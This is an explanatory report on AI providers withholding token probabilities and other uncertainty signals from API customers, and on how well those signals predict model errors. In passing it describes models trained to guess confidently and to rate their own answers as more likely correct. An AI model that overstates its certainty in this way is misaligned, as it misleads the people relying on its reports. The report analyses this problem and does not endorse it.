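# Should AI model providers give API customers the model's internal uncertainty signals?

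## What uncertainty signals does a language model produce?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each piece that could come next. Providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run these models and sell access to developers, who build products on them. Developers use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that the provider does not publish the model's parameters and developers see only what the API returns. This is usually text, but an API can also return uncertainty signals, which are numbers that indicate how likely an output is to be wrong. These signals could help developers catch mistakes, but they could also help outsiders learn things about the model that the provider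 wants to keep private.

The argument for wanting uncertainty signals starts from a comparison in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) of two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's errors get low confidence scores, so a developer can send those cases to a person or a slower check. The other model's errors look just like its correct answers, so the developer has to check every answer or accept that one in ten will be wrong.

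### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through dozens of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector that the final layer outputs for the last token is the hidden state, which holds what the network has computed about the text so far. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the hidden state's length at about 4096 numbers for gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model.

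A final matrix multiplies the hidden state and yields one score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. A logprob is the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Developers can often set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax, so raising $T$ makes the probabilities more even. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs at $T = 1$.

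Suppose a developer wants a model to file customer messages under "billing", "technical" or "other", and each label is a single token. For one message the logits are 5.05, 4.32 and 3.00. Softmax over these three gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, and the logprob of the top label is ln 0.62, or about −0.48. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

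For the three labels, the entropy is 0.30 + 0.36 + 0.20, or about 0.86 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With three options, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The entropy for this message is therefore much closer to that of an even split than a reader might guess from "62% billing" alone.

In practice, the model also assigns probability to tokens that aren't labels. It might give "billing" 0.31, "technical" 0.15 and "other" 0.04, and spread the remaining half over words that could open a sentence, such as "This". *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gets a usable score by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total for all allowed labels. For "billing", that gives 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62. The raw logprob for the same token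 would be −1.17, so a developer who compares scores across prompts needs to know whether they are normalized probabilities or raw logprobs.

APIs that return logprobs rarely return all of them. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) specifies a parameter, top_logprobs, that sets how many of the most likely tokens the API returns at each position. If a token is not among them, the developer learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one returned. The values also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks and saw the logprobs fluctuate around an average. This happens partly because providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic.

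### Five signals, and what each asks of the provider

Token probabilities are the only signal that exists by construction, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe; every other one takes extra prompting, extra computation or extra training. For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the tokens before it. A product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, though the model wavered no more at any step than it would have over a single word. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as

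$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

for an answer of $m$ tokens, and which gives 0.95 again in this case. To use token probabilities, a developer needs the provider to return the logprob of each generated token, and also those of the top few alternatives if the task is to compare labels.

An internal probe works one step earlier, on the hidden state. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped function, trained on questions with known answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a logistic regression as a point of comparison, predicting from the model's final hidden state whether its answer was correct. Reducing thousands of internal numbers to a handful of top tokens discards information that a probe can use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found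 that classifiers could recover more from the hidden states of the best layer than from the top two logits. However, relying on a probe means assuming that future questions will resemble its training examples. To offer this signal, the provider must either give developers the hidden states to train their own probes or run a probe itself and return the score.

Resampling estimates uncertainty from the model's text output alone. The developer asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and measures how much the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so if eight of ten agree, the score is 0.8. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. A single reply would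 not show this variation, but the developer has to pay for each extra sample and wait for it.

Stated confidence is a figure the model writes when the prompt asks for one, such as "73%". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these percentages from verbal hedges like "probably", which must then be converted into numbers. Both are generated text, so they need not match the model's token probabilities. Small instruction-tuned models in particular tend to write a figure near the maximum whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). The provider only has to return the text. In a hybrid method called P(True), the customer asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and then reads the probability of the token "True", which requires logprobs.

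*Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) used resampling and stated confidence because many proprietary models do not return token probabilities, which neither method needs.

The newest signal comes from models trained to give probabilities for answers fixed in advance. To share it, the provider must return a probability for each allowed answer. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes one such model, from TypeSafe AI, that generates no text, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability of a service for questions with bounded answers. A developer can imitate the format with an ordinary open model by blocking every token except the allowed labels. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) does this in a short script and warns that, without additional training, the resulting scores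 probably reflect confidence about the next token rather than the chance that the answer is correct. The difference is in the training, which the developer cannot see from outside.

### Why a token's probability is not the chance of being right

Language models are trained to predict text, which varies for reasons unrelated to truth, most obviously wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It is Paris" 0.45 and "London" 0.05. The most likely answer has a logprob of −0.69, and the entropy is about 0.86 nats, almost the same as for the customer message above. But there was real doubt about where that message belonged, and there is hardly any doubt here about the capital. Combining the two phrasings gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.20 nats.

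The example adapts one by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, who used probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and saw the entropy fall from 0.94 to 0.33 after the merger. Their method makes the merger automatic. It samples a set of answers and uses a second, smaller model to test whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster, and the method computes the entropy over clusters:

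$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of all the answers in cluster $c$. Kuhn and colleagues took these probabilities from the model. The later work by Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs only text and estimates $p(c)$ from the share of samples in each cluster. Eight samples for one meaning and two for another give 0.50 nats.

Fixed labels avoid most of this trouble. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that probability can still leak to variants that differ only in capitals or a leading space, and therefore keeps the prompt format consistent. A closed list can also mislead when it omits the right label, because the probabilities of the wrong labels still sum to 1 after normalisation and one of them may look convincing.

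Some questions have more than one good answer. A model asked which river flows through Frankfurt might split its probability between the Main and the Oder, because two German cities have that name. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. A single entropy figure does not distinguish the two, but a developer should respond to them differently, by asking the user which city they mean in the first case and looking up a source in the second.

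The more dangerous mismatch is a high probability on a false answer. If the training data repeat a popular misconception, the model can give it a probability of 0.99 and repeat it in ten out of ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors but does not help with systematic ones. Later training can also make probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models have reasonably trustworthy probabilities on multiple-choice tasks after learning to predict text, but that tuning on instructions and human ratings makes those probabilities less trustworthy, even when accuracy rises.

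### Calibration and discrimination

A developer who receives a score therefore has to test its calibration and its discrimination separately, using answers already known to be right or wrong. Calibration is how well scores match outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this definition standard for neural networks: a score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, answers with score $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. Of 100 answers scored 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its exact values.

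Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the first of these properties from a finite sample. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error is zero. The result depends on how the analyst groups answers into confidence bins, and a model can score zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

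The Brier score is harder to satisfy in that way. It is the mean squared distance between each score $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and on average only the true probabilities achieve the minimum.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and wager that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half:

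$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\bigr)$$

where $x^+$ is a correct answer and $x^-$ an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Since only the order counts, AUROC also works for signals that were never probabilities, such as entropy with its sign reversed.

Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and three ways of scoring them:

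| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 on the right answers, 0.10 on the wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.255 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 on five answers (four right), 0.60 on the other five (three right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The constant score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help pick out errors, because it gives the developer no reason to check one answer before another. Scores of 0.40 and 0.10 separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but do worse on both ECE and the Brier score. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a signal that never rose above 0.001 across 10,000 answers could still have an apparently perfect AUROC.

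The Brier column is easier to read when the score is split into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, the three parts listed in *EpiCaR* (2026). The uncertainty part depends only on the model's accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The calibration part adds a penalty for numbers that miss the observed frequencies, and the resolution part subtracts a reward for sorting answers into groups whose accuracy differs. Both are zero for the constant score, so it stays at 0.21. The perfect ranking gets the largest possible reward, 0.21, but its calibration penalty is larger, at 0.255.

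Scores that rank cases correctly can still cause errors when a developer takes the numbers at face value. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks records of an automated agent's work for failures and scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10. A cut-off of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default of 0.50 misses every failure.

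This kind of fault is easy to repair. Recalibration fits a simple function from scores to observed accuracy on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues describe one version that learns a single temperature for the logits and another, Platt scaling, that learns a slope and an offset. In the table's second row, such a function could move 0.40 close to 1 and 0.10 close to 0. Recalibration cannot make the constant 0.70 rank the answers, since any function of it gives all ten the same new score. A developer with a few hundred labelled cases can therefore use a badly scaled signal, provided it ranks answers well. Without labelled cases, the developer has to rely on the provider's numbers as they are.

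## Which providers have returned these signals, and which have stopped?

OpenAI and Google offered logprobs, then withdrew them from their strongest models. Anthropic has never offered them.

### OpenAI up to GPT-5

OpenAI opened its first commercial API in 2020 for GPT-3. Developers sent the start of a text and the model continued it. The API could also return the logprobs of the generated tokens. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access through a newer service, Chat Completions, in which the developer and model exchange messages. That service didn't return logprobs at first. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), they were added on December 15, 2023, together with the top_logprobs setting.

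The next change came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and neither returned logprobs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, still did, so for about a year developers could choose either a reasoning model or one that returned logprobs. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a reasoning model, and its flagship no longer returned logprobs.

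OpenAI launched a second interface, the Responses API, in March 2025, and it too lacked logprobs at first. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted to try the new API but needed logprobs for work. OpenAI added them later.

The fullest record of who returned what comes from Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, who needed logprobs to compare ways of grading text with a model:

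| Model | Release | Logprobs returned? | Most alternatives per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
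| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

The drop from 20 alternatives to 5 matters for classification. A developer who sorts messages into ten categories could often see a probability for every category under the old limit, but can see at most five under the new one.

### Does the GPT-5 series return logprobs?

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI still provides logprobs for GPT-5 models. According to *Don't Blame the Model*, a 2026 essay republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, it no longer provides any. Hsiao's table lists logprobs as available for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with conditions.

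OpenAI's documentation resolves most of the conflict. In the later models, access to logprobs depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens the model uses to work through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts a request for logprobs only when the developer sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-5.1 also rejects such requests at any other setting. The original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error at every setting. The essay is therefore right about the first GPT-5 models but wrong about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

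Tests posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* point to a fault in the service, though some developers concluded that OpenAI had removed support from GPT-5.2 as well when their requests began to fail. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob but produced a server error when a developer asked for two or more alternatives. A deliberate ban produces a different message, which one poster quoted: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A poster later reported that GPT-5.4 had started to work with 20 alternatives, more than Hsiao's table allows for, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

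Another gap affected developers who wanted labels in a fixed format. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature forces a model's answer to follow a template the developer supplies. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used logprobs as a confidence signal for classification sent GPT-5.1 the same greeting with and without a template. GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs without the template and none with it, while GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases.

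### GPT-6

The GPT-6 models differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting, which implies that they can still return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Sol does not have it, and neither does GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026 as its most capable model. The launch notice in OpenAI's changelog also lists logprobs as unsupported on Astra.

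The restriction applies without exception to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists logprobs and top_logprobs as unsupported parameters and tells developers who had used "none" to switch to "low".

A developer who wants token probabilities from a recent OpenAI model has to choose a smaller or older one and turn its reasoning off. The probabilities then describe the model's quick answer. Products often need the answer the model would reach after working through the problem, and the probabilities do not show how sure it would be of that one. OpenAI also sells another way to get a numerical signal, the Decisions API, which has run on GPT-6 Luna since October 2026.

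### Google's reversal

Google sells Gemini through the Gemini API, which developers can try in a tool called AI Studio, and through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Early access to logprobs was inconsistent. One developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests, and another found that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models rejected the logprobs setting.

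In July 2025 Google officially launched logprobs on Vertex AI and promoted them as a way to make products more reliable. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), by an engineer in Google's developer relations team, showed how to get up to 20 alternatives per token. In one example, Gemini labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%. Dong suggested that a product could send a case to a person when the top two logprobs are close, or accept a label only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Dong also proposed averaging the logprobs of a whole answer to judge how well retrieved documents supported it.

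About three months later, developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that Gemini API requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had worked the day before, began to fail around October 24, 2025. They could find no announcement of the change. One developer had relied on logprobs for almost a year and said that access had shifted back and forth between the Gemini API and Vertex AI, requiring code changes each time. Another found that Vertex AI still returned logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

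In 2026, the Gemini 3 models stopped returning logprobs too. Hsiao lists Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro as returning none, but developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of both had returned them through Vertex AI until the day the thread began. One developer guessed that the models were about to leave preview.

In J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer asked whether the missing logprobs in Google's newest models were a bug or a decision. The reply, which reads like one from Google's support staff, was "WAI [working as intended], logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The same developer noted that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply covers only the Gemini 3 series, so it doesn't show what Gemini 4 returns.

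### Anthropic and the open-weight developers

Anthropic's position has been the most stable. Its API has a compatibility layer that lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's service. Anthropic documented in 2025 that this layer ignores requests for logprobs, and its later documentation lists the response field for them as "always empty". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* warns that most unsupported settings produce no error. A developer who moves a product from GPT-4.1 to Claude could therefore lose its confidence scores without seeing an error. The documentation describes the field for the whole service, so the same would apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released after Hsiao's table appeared.

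Hsiao's table covers only these three companies and omits xAI's Grok. DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team have published the weights of many of their models, so a developer with enough hardware can run those models and read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, whatever the companies' own APIs return. Most developers instead rent access from a hosting company, which decides what to return.

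Hosts often don't return logprobs. In one count, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, returned them. An endpoint is one model at one host, so the same model can count several times with different results. The figure doesn't measure how much traffic goes to endpoints that return logprobs.

### What developers lost

The complaints on the companies' forums come from people who had already built something that used logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used them to score answers that a model gave from retrieved documents. The developer had to delete the logprobs setting when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked what else could supply a confidence score. In all these threads, people lost logprobs after either an unannounced change by the provider or an upgrade to a newer model.

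Forum threads show that some developers had used logprobs in the ways Google recommended in 2025. But these threads attract people with problems, so they cannot show how many products used logprobs or whether those products got worse without them.

The removal of logprobs has also limited research. Hsiao tested 18 models from several companies but could compare logprobs with stated confidence on only four, all from OpenAI, because no other leading closed-weight family still returned logprobs across several releases. Outside researchers can no longer check the logprobs of the strongest closed-weight models, so most evidence about how well logprobs predict errors comes from older or open-weight models.

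### Summaries in place of reasoning

Providers have also restricted access to the text that reasoning models write before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation still directed developers to its own API for Claude's step-by-step reasoning. By 2026, according to O'Reilly's essay, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all returned only summaries for their proprietary models, and OpenAI required a government ID to access them.

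Developers use reasoning text to diagnose wrong answers, a purpose related to that of numeric uncertainty signals. The full text can show whether the model misread the question, made a bad step in the middle, or reasoned well and then got the last token wrong. A summary may leave out the faulty step.

OpenAI's newer models also produce reasoning that developers can store but not read. When a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, the customer's software stores the conversation so far, including the model's encrypted reasoning, and sends it back with each new request. GPT-6.2 drops that reasoning if the developer edits earlier messages, and OpenAI warns that answers can then get worse.

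### The reasons providers give

The providers' public explanations are brief. OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.2, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 list the restriction without giving a reason. The error message quoted above connects the restriction to reasoning models, but providers can return logprobs for models that reason. Google returned up to 20 alternatives per token for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers.

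Google gave a fuller answer about its Interactions API, a newer interface that has no setting for logprobs. Writing as "we" in a reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the company said it had "streamlined" the service by removing candidates, the alternative complete answers that the older interface could return. It said this gives developers direct access to "the single best answer". The older interface put the logprobs inside each candidate, so the change also removed the place where developers used to find them. This explains the new interface's format but not why Google left out the logprobs, since a single answer has token probabilities too.

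### The reasons others infer

Outside observers mostly suspect that providers want to protect their models. O'Reilly's essay attributes the loss of both logprobs and reasoning text to fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Each probability gives the competitor more information than the chosen word alone. The essay mentions a second motive for withholding reasoning text, that providers want models to reason without censorship so the providers can still see safety problems.

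Forum users have offered less flattering explanations. One suggested in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that logprobs allow "revelations undesirable to OpenAI" and expose how much results vary between identical requests. Another, in the thread about GPT-5 mini, believed that OpenAI already altered the returned logprobs to hide information about special tokens, and had given up maintaining that system. Neither offered evidence about what OpenAI had decided or why.

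Another possibility is that providers reacted to extraction research, such as the 2024 estimate of a hidden state's size by Finlayson and colleagues. This explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with 20 alternatives per token in April 2025 and Google launched its feature on Vertex AI three months later, more than a year after the research appeared.

Concern about distillation explains OpenAI's pattern better. The company blocks logprobs on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models, which competitors would have most reason to copy, but still accepts requests for logprobs on cheaper models with reasoning switched off. A more ordinary explanation is that a provider might decide a reasoning model's logprobs would mislead developers more than help them. Once the model has written "so the answer is B" in its hidden reasoning, it gives the token "B" a probability close to 1, whether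 or not the reasoning was sound. The public record does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

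## How well do the signals predict errors, and does text alone do as well?

Withholding logprobs hurts developers only if logprobs predict errors better than text alone does. Logprobs predicted accuracy well in 2022 models. Training on human ratings then made them less reliable, and models that reason at length can give nearly every final answer a probability close to 1. Meanwhile, the confidence figures that models write when asked have become more useful, at least for some tasks.

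### Token probabilities before and after human feedback

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Good calibration also required listing the options in the prompt, because otherwise the model could split its probability between phrasings of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

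For open-ended questions, the researchers tested P(True), in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is true. The tasks were trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and Python code. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones. It worked better when the prompt first included several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

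These models had learned only to predict text. Commercial models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was highly calibrated before this training and less so after it.

Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in Anthropic's models and largely fixed it by dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5. If a model gives one of two labels a probability of 0.99, this correction lowers it to 0.86. Developers can recalibrate logprobs from an API in the same way, but each model needs its own temperature.

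Results on US medical licensing exam questions show why each model needs a separate correction. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time. A developer who kept the same cut-off when switching between these models would have had very different error rates.

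*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps explain how preference training damages calibration. It compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The first was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third then had preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The first two kinds of training penalize a model for inaccurate probabilities, much as the Brier score does, while preference training does not.

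*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two further causes. The first, for which it cites Kalai and colleagues, is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train models to score well on them reward confident guessing. The second is the chat format. Models tuned for conversation are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

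### What semantic entropy achieved without probabilities

Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, works with or without logprobs. Farquhar and colleagues tested it with ten answers per question on six open-weight models and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and mathematics.

Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the exact wording, and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final hidden state. The text-only version of semantic entropy did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. Developers could therefore get most of the benefit from text alone, but they would have to generate ten answers instead of one.

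Farquhar and colleagues could also use the text-only version on GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and broke them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how far those answers and the original claim agreed in meaning. The average of this score across a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

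Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Internal probes

Probes might catch some of the repeated mistakes that semantic entropy misses, since the hidden state may still contain signs of uncertainty when a model repeats an answer. The clearest test is in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which used models from three open-weight families on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The paper kept only answers that a model repeated in all eight samples. Resampling can't separate right from wrong among these answers, because they all get the same perfect score. On them, a probe beat the best single signal from the model's output by 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC. Even a probe on the hidden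 state before the model had written anything reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters classified at least 80% of cases correctly on every natural-language benchmark, while methods based on resampling stayed near chance. This conflicts with the earlier result, in which resampling beat the probe. The results may differ partly because the older probe used only the final hidden state, while the newer ones used the best layer. The match between training and test questions also matters, since the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when they trained it on one kind of question and used it on another.

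Kadavath and colleagues had already found this limit when they trained models to predict, before answering, whether the models would get a question right. Models trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and programming questions they would answer correctly, but their scores on these questions were poorly calibrated. A provider that offered every developer the same probe score would face this problem across far more subjects, because its customers ask about everything from tax forms to chemistry.

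A probe that predicts errors may only have learned to recognize hard questions, which a developer could do without access to the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass text through the same layers several times. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once difficulty was taken into account. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which recognizing difficulty cannot explain.

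*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect planted errors in three small models. The probes detected the errors with AUROCs above 0.98, compared with at most 0.62 for signals from the output. But they were no better than chance (0.49 to 0.53) at predicting whether a planted error would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A developer mainly wants to know whether the answer will be wrong, so a high detection score could be misleading.

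*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found a modest gain from using hidden states instead of logprobs. On school science questions, a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for logprobs. Almost all of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Only the providers can run the same tests on the models they sell, so outsiders don't know how much an internal probe would help on a leading closed-weight model.

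### Why a reasoning model's final answer looks certain

Logprobs have a particular weakness on models that reason before they answer. Suppose that a model, given a difficult question, reasons its way to answer A in 60% of attempts and to answer B in 40%. Each attempt ends by settling on one answer, and the model then gives that letter a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$:

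$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

For A this gives 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 0.60. An API would return only 0.99, the probability of A given the one chain the model happened to write. That is the correct probability for the next token, but it leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model would write.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when this certainty appears. They cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence, forced an immediate answer and recorded its probability. The probability usually jumped at a single sentence. In 3,119 reasoning chains from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. After that jump, the probability stayed high to the end.

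The jump often came long before the model stopped reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The later reasoning often included phrases of doubt and apparent rechecking, but these rarely changed the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the text after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they altered the same share before it.

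Scalena and colleagues studied only chains in which reasoning greatly changed the model's confidence, so the pattern may be weaker in other chains. They also tracked when answers became stable, regardless of whether the answers were right. Stability is therefore hard to use for detecting errors, because a wrong answer can become just as stable as a right one.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, show the consequences on three sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model, they compared the average probability of the tokens in the final answer with the average over the whole response:

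| Problems | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens only | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In every row, accuracy and the calibration error of the answer tokens add up to exactly 1. This happens when a model gives practically every answer a probability of 1, including the 19% of GSMHard answers that are wrong. Recalibration could lower all of these probabilities towards 0.81 but would do little to help the developer find the wrong answers.

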